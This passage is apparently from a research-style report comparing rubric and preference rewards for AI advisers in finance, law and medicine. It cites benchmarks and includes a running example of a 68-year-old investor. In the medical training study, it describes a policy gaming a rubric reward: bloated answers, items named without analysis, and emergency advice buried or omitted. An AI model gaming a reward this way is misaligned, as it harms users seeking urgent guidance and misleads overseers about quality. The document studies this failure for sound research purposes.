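| Says when to review the plan | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Weighted sum | 4.4 | 61% | 55% |
| Weighted sum with a gate | | 0% | 55% |

The polished plan wins under the weighted sum, even though the judge marked every criterion correctly. A gate sets the whole score to zero for any violation of the cash requirement.

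A large enough weight on the cash requirement could also rank every plan that meets it above every plan that doesn't. The weights of the other six criteria add up to 3.4, so a weight of 3.5 would be enough. The developer can calculate this threshold from the rubric's weights, which isn't possible with a reward model learned from comparisons.

In best-of-n selection, a gate also supplies the threshold that rankings lack. If all 16 drafts score zero, the assistant can ask a question or decline. But policy training maximises average reward, so a policy that occasionally breaks the rule can still score higher than one that never does, as it can under a very large penalty.

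The rubric also gives no credit for asking a necessary question, a flaw that neither a gate nor a larger weight would fix. Response B, which asks the woman about her cash needs before recommending anything, would earn only the 0.3 points for layout, or 7%. The developer wrote the criteria with finished plans in mind and forgot this case.

### A compliance gate for investment advisers

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIJIANBENCH*, built a gate into a test of AI investment advisers. Simulated investors trade through Chinese fund-market data from 2021 to early 2026 and can consult the adviser along the way. The researchers calibrated these investors to the overall behaviour of 7,199 real ones. An adviser's total score is

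- 0 if it fails the compliance requirement during the evaluation
- otherwise, a weighted sum of investor outcomes, business value and the quality of the advice

The compliance rules cover guaranteed returns, understated risk, invented facts, pressure to make unsuitable trades, and recommendations that conflict with an investor's constraints. The last would cover the 68-year-old's deadline.

All eight advisers passed, so the gate never affected the ranking. The benchmark shows how to write such a gate but gives little evidence about how well one works. Gong and colleagues used the benchmark only for testing, not to train a policy.

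A gate magnifies the effect of the judge's errors. On compliance, human experts' agreement with one another was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the language-model judge's agreement with them was 0.80. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 message in 100, and a single flag meant failure, an adviser who had done nothing wrong would fail 63% of evaluations with 100 messages.

Advice that scored higher for quality also did not always lead to better outcomes for investors. The language model DeepSeek V4 scored 81 for the quality of its advice, compared with 56 for a simple adviser that applied fixed suitability and risk rules. On investor outcomes, the simple adviser scored slightly higher, at 64.9 against 64.1.

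### Expert criteria in finance and law

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 criteria in total. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10. Weights of −8 to −10 are for errors that make a response "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical". Other experts judged 93.9% of the criteria valid.

The rubrics contain far more information than a preference pair. Their criteria fall into categories such as financial accuracy, risk disclosure and handling of uncertainty, so a developer can see where a model fails. The best models of November 2025 scored only 0.39 on the harder finance tasks and 0.37 on the harder legal ones.

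In PRBench, experts' weights reflect how serious an error is, but the benchmark adds up the points and has no rule that fails a response for a serious error alone. An error worth −10 can make a response harmful, yet two good features worth 5 points each cancel it out.

Akyürek and colleagues also measured how well judges apply the criteria. Two experts grading the same responses had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The chosen judge, o4-mini, had a kappa of 0.60 with the experts. Judges can therefore still disagree about whether a response meets a written criterion.

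### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides strong evidence against simple rubric rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical prompts, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria specific to each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

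Training raised coverage and lowered appropriateness, though the size of the drop depended on the judge. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, appropriateness fell 28.1 points, from 54.1 to 26.0. With Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, it fell 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, more than 2,000 characters came before the advice to call emergency services.

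The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 100 points:

- Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it added 7.3 points.
- Recommending a needless high-risk test added 0.3 points.
- Deleting the key advice cost 0.9 points.

A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the last two effects are close to zero. A policy could therefore omit the decision that mattered, mention an extra item and earn a higher reward.

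Two judges that compared answers without seeing any rubric also found signs of harm, as the physicians' criteria had. Among pairs with a clear verdict, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%. After rubric training, scores on a broader measure of appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing.

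### Do protocol-level rubrics fix the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum and proposes protocol-level rubrics. A language model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the steps of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if every criterion in it holds:

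score = (total weight of fully satisfied groups) / (total weight of all groups)

Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. With the criteria grouped, isolated facts earn much less. If a policy meets each of the other two criteria in a group 20% of the time, independently, meeting the third adds on average 4% of the group's weight.

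These are the results after training, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
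| Protocol-level rubrics plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points. A single overall grade did just as well, so the all-or-nothing groups weren't essential. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, but if all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have carried less than half of the points even after tripling.

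Shortening the answers by 42% also barely helped, raising appropriateness only to 27.1. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning much.

The table also weakens the paper's claim that the criteria weren't the problem. Adding one criterion, which required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user, recovered 8.2 points even under the weighted sum. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria test. But the gain suggests that the original rubrics omitted something important as well as combining the criteria badly.

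Even the best of these policies scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness, although the untrained model covered less. The two judges without a rubric also disagreed about the protocol-level policy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to this policy in 33% of clear verdicts, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%.

Language models gave all of these scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another overall (0.62 compared with 0.65), but it did worse on complex responses (0.45 compared with 0.57). The exact size of the fall is therefore uncertain, though judges from different model families agreed that scores fell.

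Grouping could help or hurt in the case of the 68-year-old. Suppose the developer groups her cash requirement with the explanation of why she can't afford a loss and the division of her savings. The polished plan then drops to 45% and the plain plan stays at 55%. If the developer groups the division of her savings with fees and taxes, the plain plan drops to 39% and the polished one stays at 61%. The group scores are still added together, so a violation in one group doesn't affect the points in the others. A gate on the whole response doesn't depend on how the developer sorts the criteria.

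### Criteria from patients' later care

Writing a rubric requires knowing what a good answer contains. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) took this knowledge from hospital records. They split each patient's stay at a random point and gave the policy only the earlier part. A second language model received the whole record and wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric based on what the care team did next. The researchers left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the rubrics would reflect successful care.

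Training with these rubrics raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 75.3% to 78.0%. Merging the trained model's weights with those of the original model then raised the score to 84.9%, so most of the gain came from merging. GPT-5 scored 77.8%. The test rubrics came from the same process as the training rubrics, which gives the trained model an advantage. But the trained model also improved on HealthBench, from 0.364 to 0.415.

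Later care is a useful but incomplete standard. A patient may recover despite a poor decision, and another treatment might have worked equally well. Leaving out the patients who did badly also removes many of the cases where a serious mistake would be easiest to identify.

Four physicians then compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Two orthopaedic surgeons, who judged spine cases, preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-5's 86% of the time. Two family doctors, who judged cases involving obesity, preferred them 48% of the time. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons wanted exhaustive answers, while the family doctors wanted the conclusion first and fewer unnecessary tests.

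The rubrics had not captured this difference, although the physicians considered 89% of the criteria relevant. The physicians also commented that the model sometimes proposed a new drug without mentioning what the patient was already taking, which could hide a dangerous interaction. Nagar and colleagues recommend adding an explicit criterion for this.

### Learning rubrics from rankings

Developers can also extract criteria from existing preference pairs. In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a large language model analyses both responses in a pair, quotes evidence for each strength and weakness, and writes a short rubric that explains the difference. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge applying it to the same pair reaches the annotator's original verdict.

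The study used 3,000 pairs to train a smaller model to write rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter judge guided by these rubrics, with no further training, averaged 85.8% on three general benchmarks. The best scalar reward model in the study, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 81.4%. On the hardest part of one benchmark, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, the judge scored 81.1% and the scalar models scored between 44.8% and 54.3%.

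Rubrics learned from rankings can make a judge less easily misled by style. But they inherit errors in the rankings, because the filter keeps only rubrics that agree with the label. If annotators preferred the 80% stock plan, a rubric that rewarded decisiveness would pass, and one that rewarded considering the woman's deadline would not. Liu and colleagues didn't test their method on specialised advice.

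Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, keep the written criteria but learn how much each answer reveals, as statisticians do with exam questions. The probability that a response of quality z meets a criterion is

P(criterion met) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ converts a number into a probability using a bell curve. The difficulty b is the quality at which half of responses meet the criterion, and the discrimination a measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. If a response's quality is 1 point above b, it passes 98% of the time when a is 2, but only 58% when a is 0.2. The reward is the quality that best explains all the response's passes and failures, under a mild assumption that extreme qualities are rare.

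Across four datasets, policies trained this way met a share of the criteria 1.7 percentage points higher than policies trained on a weighted sum. The model can also pick the most informative criteria to check, and it came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with half as many checks. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 1.7-point gain could partly be luck.

The method could make hard constraints even less effective. It assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality. If polished and plain plans miss the woman's deadline equally often, meeting the deadline is a poor indicator of that quality, so the method gives this criterion a low discrimination and missing the deadline barely lowers the reward. Yazdani and colleagues distinguish how much a criterion should count from how well it indicates quality, and a hard constraint should be weighted by how much it should count.

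### Learning rankings from rubrics

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) divided the quality of Chinese legal writing into style, legal elements (such as facts and statutes) and reasoning, with help from legal experts. They wrote a rubric for each, used the rubric scores to form preference pairs, and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the pairs.

They then tested how well each method selects responses. For style, the table gives the share of pairs in which the method preferred the genuine text to a model-written one. For the other two, it gives the score of whichever of five responses the method chose.

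| Selection method | Style | Legal elements | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice or average of the five | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rubric | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Reward model trained on the rubric's pairs | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| General reward model (Skywork) | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

The reward models outperformed the rubrics that had produced their training data. Cai and colleagues explain that a rubric often gives different responses the same score, while a fitted model can learn finer distinctions. The general Skywork model, which never used the legal rubrics, also outperformed those rubrics on legal elements and reasoning. General preferences can evidently contain useful signals that a carefully written legal rubric lacks.

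Training policies on the legal reward models raised the score for legal elements from 60.6 to 66.7, but the score for reasoning only from 56.0 to 56.4. Cai and colleagues didn't train a policy directly on the rubrics or on the Skywork model, so it's unclear whether converting rubrics into rankings is the best way to train a policy. The style rubric rewards resemblance to Chinese court judgments, which may suit a drafting tool better than an assistant explaining a tenant's rights.

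### Written requirements and unwritten judgement

Annotators have to notice the woman's deadline in every comparison, and the learned penalty for omitting it shrinks each time one of them misses it. A rubric writer has to think of the deadline only once per prompt, or just once if the rule applies to all clients. This favours rubrics for requirements that experts can state clearly, such as deadlines, contraindications and the right jurisdiction.

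If a rubric omits a requirement, however, the omission affects every response, and training can exploit it. The medical policy could recommend needless tests without penalty because no criterion forbade them. An annotator comparing whole answers might have objected to the tests without a written rule. Experts may also be unable to state everything that guides their judgement, as the business-proposal experiment suggested.

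Developers could use each method where it is stronger. A gate would first remove plans that break a stated constraint, and a reward model trained on experts' rankings would then choose among the rest. Researchers have tested parts of this design. Safe RLHF tested a separate cost model, and Liu, Cai and their colleagues tested conversions between rubrics and rankings. None of them tested the whole design on financial advice.

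Experts' rankings would also help the developer maintain the rubric. If planners repeatedly prefer plans that score lower, the developer can ask them why. The reason may be taste or a missing criterion, as with the drug interactions that the physicians noticed in the hospital study.
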